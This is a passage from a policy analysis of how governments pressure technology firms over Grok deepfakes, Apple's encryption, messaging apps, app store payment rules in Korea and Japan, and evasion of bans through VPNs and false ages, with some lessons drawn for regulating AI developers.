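Ofcom acted quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening a formal case a week later. But on 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate the illegal images people made in Grok's separate app. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services on which users share material with each other. If a chatbot makes an image for one person without searching the internet, the image is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the person can share it with other users of the chatbot. Even for pornography, the provider's duty is to check users' ages. The same gap affects ChatGPT and Claude, which most people use in private conversations of this kind.

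Ofcom could ask a court to block X, but it said the law sets a high bar for this and it was unlikely to make such requests routinely. It chose instead to gather evidence, partly by testing X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October it had made no findings. The one clear result reported in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is that X immediately fixed a fault Ofcom had found, which let some accounts see pornography on X without proving their age. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

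In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that X and xAI had broken Canadian law by using people's personal information to make sexualised images without their consent. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they made, but the commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool and offered it as part of a business. He also found that he had jurisdiction, since X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million.

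But Canada's privacy commissioner could only make recommendations, and he said his office lacked the powers to enforce the law effectively, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. xAI accepted some of the recommendations (BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*). The commissioner acknowledged that xAI had added several layers of safeguards, but he left the complaint unresolved because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked.

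The EU opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not decided the case by 3 December. Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She wonders whether Europe needs new bans on AI tools or should enforce the rules it already has. She is right that a new law does little if nobody enforces it, but the EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images has the advantage of applying to the AI system directly. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission may have to show that Grok is part of X or closely tied to it.

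### When a company holds a product back

When a company keeps a new product out of a country, as Meta at first did with Threads in the EU, it puts pressure on the government without taking anything away from existing users.

A company that blames a law for a delay may need time to comply, but it may also want the law changed, or it may have planned to launch first in its biggest or easiest markets. Ministers can best test the company's explanation by checking whether it also delayed the product in similar countries without the law. If it did, the law probably had little to do with the delay. If the company changes the product to meet the rule before launching, the rule has worked, though the product arrived late. If the government weakens the rule before the launch, the company may have been using the delay to bargain.

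If a company launches a delayed service when neither the law nor the service has changed, it may have needed time for legal advice or exaggerated the problem, and outsiders can't easily tell which. While the service is still held back, a government could ask the company which provision prevents the launch and what change would allow it. If the company can't answer, ministers should be slow to amend the law.

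### Market size and results

The EU is by far the largest market in these cases, but it had not reached a decision after ten months, while Italy, acting alone, got most of what it asked for in one month. The table gives each economy's approximate share of world output outside the United States and China.

| Government | Share of output | What it wanted | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
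| Italy | 4% | Privacy notices, ways to object, age checks | Suspended ChatGPT for about four weeks | OpenAI complied, partly across Europe |
| Indonesia | 2% | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes | Blocked Grok for about three weeks | Assurances from X |
| Malaysia | Under 1% | The same | Blocked Grok for nearly two weeks | Assurances from X |
| Philippines | Under 1% | The same | Blocked Grok for five days | Block came after X's changes |
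| Britain | 6% | Protection from illegal images | Investigated X | Age-check fault fixed, no findings by October |
| Canada | 3% | Consent and effective safeguards | Found a breach, without a penalty | Some recommendations accepted |
| EU | 30% | Assessment and reduction of risks | Investigated X | No decision by early December |

Italy could act quickly because the Garante had the power to suspend OpenAI's data processing before finishing its inquiry. It then gave OpenAI a list of specific tasks and a date by which the company could restore service to its users. Ofcom can impose far larger fines than the Garante's €15 million, but only after completing a long procedure.

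The demands also differed. OpenAI could satisfy Italy by adding web pages, forms and a question about age, whereas stopping Grok from making sexual images of real people meant restricting a feature xAI had advertised. None of these governments asked for a change as expensive as retraining a frontier model or delaying its release worldwide, so these cases don't show whether a suspension would be enough to make a company do either.

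These governments could also do without the services fairly easily. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy suspended it, and few organisations depended on it. Suspending ChatGPT or Claude in Britain today would interrupt work in banks and hospitals, and the developer would know that ministers wanted to end the suspension quickly. A government could reduce the damage by suspending only the dangerous feature, or by stopping new sales while existing business customers kept their access, but either option would also put less pressure on the developer.

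A mid-sized state that wants to copy Italy would need a law that lets its regulator suspend an AI service for a short period, with a right of appeal and a published list of conditions for restoring the service. The regulator should also test the service before lifting the suspension. A test like the one the Reuters reporters ran would take a day or two from inside the country.

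## When a demand reaches users worldwide: encryption and Apple in the UK

OpenAI could meet most of Italy's conditions by changing what people in Italy saw. Other demands can't be met one country at a time, because the change would make the product less safe for everyone who uses it. The clearest examples involve encryption, above all the British government's attempt to access Apple customers' encrypted data.

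### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys. The company that carries or stores the data has only the scrambled version, so it cannot give the police readable data, even if they bring a warrant.

Apple's online storage service, iCloud, offers two levels of protection. Under the standard level, Apple keeps the encryption keys to most of what its customers store, so it can help customers who forget their passwords and hand over data in response to a warrant. Under Advanced Data Protection (ADP), which customers have to switch on, the keys stay on customers' own devices. Apple lists ten kinds of data that ADP covers, including photos, notes and phone backups. Backups are especially useful to investigators because a backup under standard protection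 can contain the key to a person's stored messages. Apple can't recover ADP-protected data for customers who lose both their devices and their means of recovery.

To give a government access to data protected by ADP, Apple would have to keep copies of the keys or write software that could fetch them. Hackers and dishonest employees could try to use the same route, and other governments could demand the same access. Chinese hackers did something similar in 2024, when they broke into American telephone networks and copied information that the police had requested under court orders.

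The British government replies that a judge must approve access to a suspect's data, as with a house search. Customers who never switch on ADP already trust Apple to guard their keys, so a back door would make little difference to them. But people who do switch it on have chosen not to rely on Apple, and they would lose that protection wherever they lived.

### What a British notice can require

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which obliges it to build and maintain the means to help when it receives a warrant. This can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance. The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.

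The home secretary can send a notice to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. The British Parliament has therefore expressly granted the kind of worldwide power that an Australian judge could not find in eSafety's legislation. The home secretary must first consult the company and consider the cost, the technical difficulty and the number of users. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. As the Act now stands, a notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements, and the government can ask a court to enforce it. Apple has shops and offices in Britain, so it could hardly ignore a British injunction.

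A company that objects to a notice has 28 days to ask the home secretary for a review, according to a Home Office policy paper on the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*. A board of technical experts considers the feasibility and cost, and a judicial commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. The company need not comply during the review, but a 2024 amendment stops it from making changes that would reduce the access investigators already have. That could delay the launch of a new encrypted service, but it would not stop a company from withdrawing one, since withdrawal makes access easier.

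The company's last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, often partly in secret.

### Apple and the Home Office

The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to ADP data worldwide. Two weeks later Apple stopped new British customers from switching ADP on. It said existing users would have to switch it off themselves, because Apple can't do it for them. Apple had set no deadline for this by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Britons who switched ADP on in time have therefore kept it for almost two years.

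If the press reports were right, the notice covered customers everywhere, so closing ADP to Britons could not satisfy it. Apple also challenged the notice in the tribunal. The government wanted to keep the whole case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal confirmed that Apple was suing the home secretary over the power to give such notices.

In August the tribunal set out "assumed facts", which allow judges to hear legal arguments in public without confirming what the government has done. Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data* reports that the assumed obligations applied to iCloud users globally, but allowed access only to the data of people named or covered in specific warrants. The article wrongly treats these facts as confirmation of the order's terms, when the tribunal had only agreed to assume them.

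American officials had meanwhile taken up the case. President Trump said the British demand was like something you hear about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted an unnamed British official who said that the dispute had greatly annoyed the US vice-president and that the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced in a post that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. The Home Office would not confirm that any notice existed.

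The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the new order reportedly covered only British users. On 6 October, the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a surveillance law specialist at University College London, suggested that Apple might have decided it was unlikely to defeat the narrower order. Apple's second case, brought in July 2026, counts against this explanation.

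The tribunal ended the official silence on 19 November 2026 by confirming that Apple had received a notice. Its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled that the government had failed to show that confirming this would harm national security. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the judges inferred that the government had authorised press briefings. The government had also let Apple brief members of the US administration. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe the ruling as the first in which a British court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

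It is now official that Apple has a notice and is challenging it. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). But the terms remain secret, and only press reports support the claim that they now apply just to British users.

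The two sides hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act lets the government regulate the privacy services a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes too much with human rights. It can cite a case about Telegram in which the European Court of Human Rights treated a general weakening of encryption as disproportionate. If the notice does date from September 2025, it will lapse in September 2027 unless the government renews it, so ministers may have to decide on renewal soon after the hearing.

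### Who gave way

If the reports about the second notice are accurate, Britain gave up its claim on foreign users' data but got much of the access it wanted to British users' data. Most new British iCloud data now has standard protection, so Apple can decrypt it in response to a warrant. Martin concludes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing ADP. Apple kept its promise never to build a back door, and it lost little revenue because ADP is free. The withdrawal mainly hurt British customers who wanted the feature.

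Apple's withdrawal alone did not persuade the Home Office. The reported retreat came six months later, after American officials had intervened, and the Financial Times' sources attributed it to those officials. The same sources said that by October 2025 Washington was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order. This is consistent with Gabbard's announcement, which concerned Americans' data and did not help British customers.

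Secrecy also weakened the government's position, because ministers could not explain the demand to the public, answer Apple's supporters or say what they had conceded. Tim Stevens, a security researcher at King's College London, told The Record that refusing to comment left the government unable to control the story. Secrecy can be necessary to protect a live investigation, but it puts a government at a disadvantage in a public dispute with a company that has hundreds of millions of customers.

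### Signal and WhatsApp threaten to go

Britain had faced similar resistance over the Online Safety Act, which lets Ofcom make services look for child abuse material, even in private messages. An end-to-end encrypted service can't search messages on its servers, so it would have to scan them on each user's phone before sending them. Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, said in February 2023 that it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, said it would not comply, even if that meant being blocked. To enforce the law, ministers would then have had to cut off an app that tens of millions of Britons used.

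In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. Both companies treated this as a concession, but the government insisted its policy had not changed. Parliament kept the power in the Act, and both apps stayed in the UK. Each side could therefore claim success without finding out whether the other would carry out its threat.

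Canada's government has conceded less. It first proposed wider powers to obtain digital evidence in a 2025 border security bill, then introduced a separate bill, C-22. In June 2026, Signal, the search company DuckDuckGo and several VPN providers were considering leaving Canada or cutting back their services (Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill*). The government cut short the debate in the House of Commons, which passed the bill that month.

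Signal repeated in October that it would not comply with the bill (Nichols (2026), *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply with Bill C-22*). Apple told senators in November that it would not build back doors. Google warned them about secret orders and requirements to keep records of people's communications for months (Blake (2026), *Apple and Google Tell Senators Why Canada's Spy Bill Is a Bad Idea*). The government answered that the bill required no back doors and that companies could refuse any order that would create a "systemic vulnerability", according to the anoni.net article *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026).

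On 3 December the Senate rejected a clearer safeguard for encryption by 49 votes to 13, then passed the bill by 58 to 6 and returned it to the Commons with modest amendments. Geist (2026) points out in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the bill's supporters called the safeguard both unnecessary and harmful to investigations. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the bill already prevents orders that weaken encryption, a clause that says so shouldn't hinder investigations. The companies will have to carry out their threats only if the bill becomes law and the government gives them an order they can't accept.

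### Why the threats were believable

A messaging company can't easily build a weaker version for one country. When someone in London writes to someone in Toronto, both phones hold the conversation, so scanning the British phone also exposes the Canadian's messages. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said in 2023 that 98 per cent of its users lived outside Britain. If its profits were spread the same way, WhatsApp would rather lose Britain than accept a worldwide change that drove away more than 2 per cent of its users.

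iCloud accounts are easier to separate. Apple could put British customers on standard protection and leave everyone else's ADP intact, which is broadly what it did. It could not secretly copy the keys of British customers while telling them that only they held them. Customers elsewhere would have no way to know whether Apple was doing the same to them.

Refusing also protected these companies' appeal to users. Many people choose Signal because it can't read their messages, so a back door would give them little reason to stay. People use WhatsApp and Apple products for other reasons too, but both companies have made privacy a large part of their reputation.

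Signal had the least money to lose. It is funded by donations, so its yearly profit from Britain in the stay-or-leave test used earlier is roughly zero, and the burden of even a demand that is easy to meet could outweigh it. But Signal also cares about its British users, who would lose a safe way to communicate if it left, so it would presumably leave only if it thought compliance would do more harm. WhatsApp had more business at stake, which may be why it proposed to wait until it was blocked. Apple, which also sells phones and computers in Britain, had far more to lose than either, and it removed one free feature.

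### Which AI demands are like this

A demand for a copy of a frontier model's weights comes closest. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. If a thief took them from a government computer in Canberra, the developer would lose control of the model everywhere. Suppose that giving Britain a copy raised the yearly chance of theft by 5 percentage points, and that a theft would cost Anthropic half its worldwide profit (both figures are invented). The expected loss would be about $1 billion a year, more than the $810 million that Britain is worth to the company. Anthropic's threat to leave would then be believable, even though it has much more revenue at stake than Signal did.

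However, the government may not need a copy of the model. Its testers can run their tests on the developer's servers, and the developer can give them a version without the usual safeguards. Few customers buy an AI model because no government has tested it, so a developer that threatened to leave over such a test would have a much weaker case than Signal.

Whether an AI company can hand over a user's conversations depends on how its service works. A chatbot normally has to process a user's words in readable form, and many developers store the conversations. OpenAI already refers some users to the police. A warrant for one Canadian's chats is therefore much like a warrant for an iCloud account with standard protection. The company can comply without creating a new security weakness, and it can limit its response to that person.

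A standing power to search everyone's conversations would be more serious, especially if it were secret and covered users abroad. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a German bank, for example, would be unlikely to send its clients' details to a model if it thought British officials could read them. Some AI services also promise that not even their operator can read what users send. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, to work this way. Demanding readable copies from such a service would raise the same problem as demanding ADP data.

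A secret instruction that made a model obey one government, or report on its users, would be even worse. Customers in other countries could not tell whether their version contained it, and a hacker who discovered it might be able to use it too.

An AI law could let a developer refuse any order that would expose its model weights or weaken security for users abroad, with a court to settle disputes. Canada's exception for systemic vulnerabilities offers a starting point for such a rule. The developer would then find it harder to defend refusing the safety tests or incident reports a government wants, because it could no longer cite those dangers as its reason.

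## When a company complies in form only: app store laws in Korea and Japan

A company can also obey a rule and keep most of the profit the rule was meant to threaten. Apple and Google did this in South Korea after parliament banned them from forcing app developers to use their payment systems. Japan's later, broader law has changed more, but rival payment systems have not caught on there either.

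### What the app stores charge

When someone buys extra lives in an iPhone game, Apple takes the payment, keeps a commission and passes the rest to the developer. Google does the same on most Android phones. The standard commission has long been 30 per cent, though some developers qualify for 15 per cent. A payment company would charge a few per cent to handle the same purchase. Apple and Google say the difference pays for running the store, checking apps and building the tools that developers use.

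Both companies used to require developers to sell digital goods through the store's own payment system. This kept out cheaper systems and made the commission easy to collect, because the money reached the store first. Developers mostly wanted a lower commission, but a law can allow other payment systems without lowering it.

### Korea's ban on forced payment

On 31 August 2021 Korea became the first country to pass a law against app stores forcing the use of their own payment systems, as Cha reported in *The World's First Korean In-App Payment Regulation*. The law amended the Telecommunications Business Act, which already covered conduct abroad that affects Korean users. The communications regulator expected some evasion, and its 2022 decree also counted indirect restrictions on other payment methods as forcing, according to Cha's *Follow-up Measures for Google Fair Trade Act Released*.

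Google then let developers offer another payment system inside their apps and cut its commission by four percentage points. PYMNTS's *Google's Latest App Store Payment Policy Raises Concerns in Korea* lists the new rates as 6 per cent for e-books, down from 10, and up to 26 per cent for popular games. Kang's *Following Google, Apple also enforces in-app payments* reports that Apple submitted a similar plan in March 2022. Neither company let an app link to a website where customers could pay.

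Apple added conditions that made the new option a nuisance. Its developer guide, *Distributing apps using a third-party payment provider in South Korea*, requires a separate version of the app for Korea, and that version cannot also offer Apple's own payment system. Customers must click through a notice that the app "does not support the App Store's private and secure payment system". The developer has to report its sales to Apple every month, and Apple can audit them.

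The table compares a 10,000-won purchase (about $7.50) under the old and new systems, excluding tax. It assumes the outside payment company charges 3 per cent.

| Developer and payment system | Store's commission | Outside payment fee | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate, store's system | 3,000 won | – | 7,000 won |
| Standard rate, outside system | 2,600 won | 300 won | 7,100 won |
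| Apple's 15% rate, Apple's system | 1,500 won | – | 8,500 won |
| The same developer, outside system | 2,600 won | 300 won | 7,100 won |

A developer on the standard rate gains 100 won by switching, and would gain nothing if the outside company charged 4 per cent. If one customer in 70 abandoned the purchase at the unfamiliar payment page, the developer would earn less than before switching. The Investor reports that Apple excluded outside payments from some of its discount programmes. Developers in those programmes, shown in the last two rows, would lose 1,400 won on each purchase by switching.

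Tax makes Apple's offer even worse. Apple charges its reduced commission of 26 per cent on the price including value-added tax, but since January 2023 it has apparently charged Korean developers its ordinary commission on the price before tax. On a 10,000-won purchase with 10 per cent tax included, the ordinary commission is about 2,730 won and the reduced one is 2,600. This cuts the advertised saving of 400 won to less than 130, which is not enough to pay the outside company.

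### Five years to the first fine

The regulator began investigating in August 2022. In October 2023 it proposed fines of 47.5 billion won for Google and 20.5 billion for Apple, but they could not take effect until its commissioners voted on them. The vote took another three years, mainly because the regulator had too few members to function and the government then replaced it with a new body, the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC). The chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the KMCC acknowledged that trade relations with the United States complicated the matter, but he still thought three years was far too long (안 and 서, 2026, *구글·애플 인앱결제 과징금 3년째 지연*).

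On 28 October 2026 the KMCC fined Google 42.9 billion won and Apple 20.81 billion, or $47.6 million in total. It found that the 26 per cent commission and the conditions attached to it had in effect forced developers to use the stores' own payment systems (Nam 2026, *Korea fines Google, Apple combined $47.6 mil. over in-app payment practices*). It also penalised both for unexplained delays in reviewing apps, and Apple for charging Korean developers on less favourable terms than foreign ones. The companies must let apps link to outside payment pages and revise their commissions within three months of receiving the order.

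The Korean law was worded well enough to catch compliance in form only, but its penalties were too low. The maximum fine is 1 to 2 per cent of the related Korean revenue, using the yearly average of the previous three years, which at the top rate is about a week's revenue (안 and 정, 2026, *구글·애플 '인앱결제 강제' 과징금 637억⋯3년 만에 결론*). The Investor cites an estimate that Apple collected 149.6 billion won in extra commission between 2015 and 2023 by charging Korean developers on prices that included tax, seven times its whole fine.

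A company that cares only about money will keep up a banned practice if

G × T > p × F

where G is the yearly gain from the practice, T the number of years before the regulator stops it, p the chance that the regulator ever does, and F the fine. The Korean rules took effect in March 2022, so T was more than four and a half years. Even if Apple and Google had been certain of the maximum fine, it would have paid them to go on if the practice raised their Korean app store revenue by about 0.4 per cent a year.

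### What Google agreed to change

On 3 December two Google vice-presidents visited the KMCC's chair and promised to carry out the order. Google will allow links to outside payment from 31 December and lower its fees. It had already announced the payment changes in March, with the same starting date for Korea. The headline of an article by 유 (2026) in the business outlet Newsway, *거세지는 앱마켓 압박에···구글 '백기', 애플은?*, therefore gives the order too much credit when it describes Google as raising the white flag. Developers in the United States, Britain and Europe got outside billing on 30 June, according to Moon (2026), *Google will open the Play Store to outside billing on June 30*.

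The new fees are still an improvement for developers. 서 (2026), in *구글, 앱마켓 수수료 최저 10%로 낮춘다…외부결제 선택권 확대*, reports that Google will take 10 per cent of a developer's first $1 million a year and of all subscriptions. Above $1 million, the fee for an established app will normally be 25 per cent, or 20 per cent when the customer pays through a link to a website. On a 10,000-won purchase through such a link, Google would take 2,000 won and the outside payment company 300, leaving the developer 7,700, compared with 7,000 under the original system.

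The KMCC does seem to have won some smaller changes. Apps will be able to show the final price under each payment method, so customers can see any saving a developer passes on. Google must also tell developers where their app is in the review process and explain any delay. Apple disputes the decision and has to file its own plan in December.

### Japan's smartphone act

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect on 18 December 2025. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines on smartphones. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the country's competition authority, decides which companies are large enough to fall under the Act, and has designated Apple, Apple's Japanese subsidiary iTunes, and Google.

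Under the Act, designated companies may not block rival app stores, prevent apps from using other payment systems or linking to websites, favour their own services in search results, or use data about rival apps to compete with them. They must also let users choose their browser and search engine, and report to the JFTC every year on how they comply.

Japan's law lets a company restrict rival stores or payments when this is necessary for security, privacy or the protection of children, and no milder measure would work. The exception is reasonable, since a rival store could spread malware, but it also gives a company a respectable excuse for hindering competition. Apple requires apps from rival stores to pass a basic security check, and says in its announcement of the changes (2025) that the law creates new privacy and security risks. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) has to judge whether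 each safeguard is necessary, and it needs technical staff to do so.

Apple cut its fees on the day the Act took effect. MLex's *Apple revises iOS rules in Japan to comply with new competition law* (2025) reports a new standard commission of 21 per cent, plus 5 per cent for developers that keep using Apple's payment system. Apple charges 15 per cent on sales through a link to a website and 5 per cent on apps from rival stores. Google already let developers of other apps in Japan offer their own payment system beside Google's, with four percentage points off the fee, and it extended this scheme to games. Google's financial terms were therefore much the same as in Korea.

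The next table applies Apple's Japanese terms to a purchase of the same value, again assuming a 3 per cent outside fee and no tax.

| How the customer pays in Japan | Apple's share | Outside payment fee | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's system | 2,600 won | – | 7,400 won |
| Another system inside the app | 2,100 won | 300 won | 7,600 won |
| A website linked from the app | 1,500 won | 300 won | 8,200 won |
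| An app from a rival store | 500 won | 300 won | 9,200 won, less the rival store's fee |

In Japan, Apple lowered its total charge from 30 to 26 per cent, but developers still had little reason to leave its payment system. On a 10,000-won sale, a developer that changed nothing gained 400 won. Switching to another payment system inside the app adds only 200 more, and that gain would disappear if one customer in 38 gave up at the new payment page. Website links look much better, but a developer using them would still be worse off if more than a tenth of customers failed to complete the purchase.

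Take-up has been poor. In August 2026 eight trade bodies, including the Mobile Content Forum, complained that the Act had not achieved its purpose and called for proper enforcement (ケータイ Watch, *「スマホ新法」施行半年も代替アプリストア・決済浸透せず、MCFなどが法の適正な執行を訴え*, 2026). The trade bodies represent companies that would profit from lower fees, but the sums above support their complaint. The JFTC does not appear to have issued a formal order against either company in the Act's first year.

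### One ban or many duties

Korea banned a particular practice, and its regulator then had to prove that each company's new terms amounted to the banned practice. Japan's law covers more practices, which makes it harder for companies to replace one obstacle with another. If Apple opens its payment system but hides rival stores, the JFTC can act on that too. The yearly reports also give the JFTC a regular chance to demand changes before it has built a case.

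The bigger difference may be in the fines. Japan can charge 20 per cent of the relevant sales during the whole period of the breach, so the fine grows as the breach continues. In the inequality above, F rises with T, and delay is no longer profitable in itself. A company certain of being fined would benefit from continuing only if it gained more than 20 per cent of those sales. However, the JFTC has issued no orders so far, which gives companies some reason to hope it never will.

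Japan's law does not deserve all the credit for Apple's fee cut. By the end of 2025 Apple was also under pressure over its commission in Europe and the United States, and it might eventually have lowered the fee in Japan anyway. But Apple made the cut on the day the Act took effect, whereas Korean developers waited more than four years for one from Google.

Apple does not seem to have withheld any feature from Japan because of the Act, although in 2024 it kept iPhone Mirroring, which displays a phone's screen on a Mac, out of the EU over a similar law. Japanese users also gained a feature that affects AI companies. MacRumors' *Japan App Store Gets Alternative Marketplaces, Third-Party Payments and More* (2025) notes that the iPhone's side button can now start another company's voice assistant instead of Siri.

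The changes hardly spread abroad. Engadget's *Apple opens up iOS in Japan in response to new regulations* points out that users elsewhere got none of them. Each app store account is tied to a country, so the store's operator can easily charge different fees in each country. Australian developers will get rival stores and payment systems from March 2027 because an Australian court ordered it, and Britain is working on its own payment rules.

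Google's December promise to Korea is a partial exception. 박 (2026) reports in *구글, 연말부터 앱 외부결제 허용...방미통위 시정명령 이행키로* that the new payment screens and clearer app reviews will become part of Google's worldwide policy. Google made no such promise about fees. The changes to screens and reviews are inexpensive, and Google would gain little by keeping its reviews obscure in other countries.

### Checking whether an AI company has changed anything

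AI developers can also comply with many safety duties in form only. A company required to have a safety policy can publish one that describes what it already does. If the law requires it to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, it can run a short, easy test, file the result and release the model unchanged. Korea's AI Basic Act is vulnerable to this because it leaves the testing to developers.

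A regulator therefore needs its own measure of the outcome, like eSafety's survey of children's accounts. For app payments, it could have compared what a developer keeps under each system after all fees, which would have quickly shown that the Korean terms complied only in form. For a dangerous capability, the regulator could have outside experts try to get weapons advice from the model on sale and record how often they succeed. A developer whose safeguards were easy to get around would then fail, even if it had filed an impressive test report.

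A company can meet some measures without behaving any better. It may report few incidents only because it isn't looking for them. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to refuse those and little else, so testers need to keep the questions secret and change them often. That requires people who understand the models well enough to invent new attacks.

It also requires someone with the authority to act on the findings. Korea's investigators took about fourteen months to propose a penalty, then waited three years for a commission that could impose it. App store terms changed little in the meantime, so the order was still of some use. A frontier developer would have replaced its model several times in that period. A power to suspend services quickly, like the one Italy used against ChatGPT, would avoid this delay if the regulator's staff could use it without waiting for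 a full vote.

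## How bans and geoblocks leak

If a government suspends an AI service, some people will find a way to keep using it. How much that matters depends on who they are, because a student using a VPN is worth far less to a developer than a bank with a yearly contract.

### How a company works out where its users are

A company can't observe a user's country directly, so it has to infer it from other evidence.

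| Evidence | What it shows | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the public internet | People using a VPN or an office network abroad |
| Payment card | Where a bank issued the card | Free users, and people whose access somebody else pays for |
| Phone number | Which country issued the number | People with a foreign number |
| App store account | The country in which the user registered | People who registered elsewhere or use the website |
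| Identity check | Who the user is | People using an account that somebody else opened |

Combining these signals helps, but the company still has to decide what to do when they conflict. A Briton on holiday in Spain has a Spanish network address and a British card, while a Spanish student in Leeds has the reverse. A company that blocks anyone with at least one British signal will cut off the holidaymaker as well as people in Britain. If it blocks only people whose signals are all British, it will miss the student. Identity checks are the most reliable way to establish who someone is, but they don't prove where that person is, and few AI services require them of every user. Anthropic, for example, could not check its users' nationality when the US government restricted two of its models in June 2026.

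A ban leaks less if the developer cooperates, because an internet provider can act only on network traffic.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best-known study of an AI ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), examined Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023. It compared the public activity of about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to release a finished version of a program, but the effect then disappeared.

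Italians also looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Over the week, about 10 per cent more Italians than expected used unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost two days finding a way round the ban and then went back to normal.

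The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence because releases are rare and broader measures of output showed no significant change. The researchers replaced the paper a year later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and finds no significant overall effect on output. Italians were about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported fault or task) on a given day, but less experienced programmers produced slightly more than before. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

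*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent at first. It notes that evasion makes such estimates too low, because they average people who lost ChatGPT with people who kept it. If, for illustration, a quarter of the programmers had evaded the ban, the fall among the rest would have been 8.7 ÷ 0.75, or 11.6 per cent.

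Nobody knows the real share, because none of these studies could observe who used a VPN, and people who searched for one may not have used it. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, so most evasion probably happened on people's own computers.

### VPNs and age checks in Britain and Australia

Britain has better figures on VPN use. On 25 July 2025, pornography sites and some other services had to start checking users' ages properly. Proton VPN reported that its hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 per cent, according to TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025), but that figure covers only one company's new customers at the busiest moment. Ofcom's figures for the whole market, reported by The Independent, show a smaller rise, from about 650,000 daily VPN users before the change to more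 than 1.4 million in mid-August. By November the number had fallen to 900,000, according to BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government.

The lasting increase was therefore about 250,000 people a day, or less than half a per cent of the population. The count covers VPN apps, so it probably misses some use on computers. Meanwhile, people completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*. One person may have completed several, but many adults evidently complied.

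Pornhub lost 31 per cent of its British visitors between July and August. Some of them presumably came back through a VPN and were counted as foreign, and others may have moved to sites without checks, so the fall doesn't measure how many people stopped watching pornography.

Children have easier ways to get round age checks than using a VPN. BMG Research surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, and 39 per cent said they had got round a check. Only 10 per cent had done so by changing their apparent location, while 24 per cent had pretended to be someone else, most often by giving a false date of birth. More than half had chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check. These figures are self-reported, and many of the checks the children got round were tick boxes that Ofcom does not regard as effective.

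Australia's under-16 ban has leaked in a similar way. A poll by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, found that 61 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds who had accounts before the ban still had access, according to Particle.news' *Australia's Under‑16 Social Media Ban Faces Widespread Evasion*. The children reported little VPN use. Many had changed their birth dates, got older friends to open accounts or fooled software that estimates age from a face. The regulator, eSafety, expects platforms to try to stop children from using VPNs to appear to be abroad, but would not tell TechRadar how. On this evidence, eSafety would achieve more by making platforms improve their age checks than by focusing on VPNs.

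### American models in China

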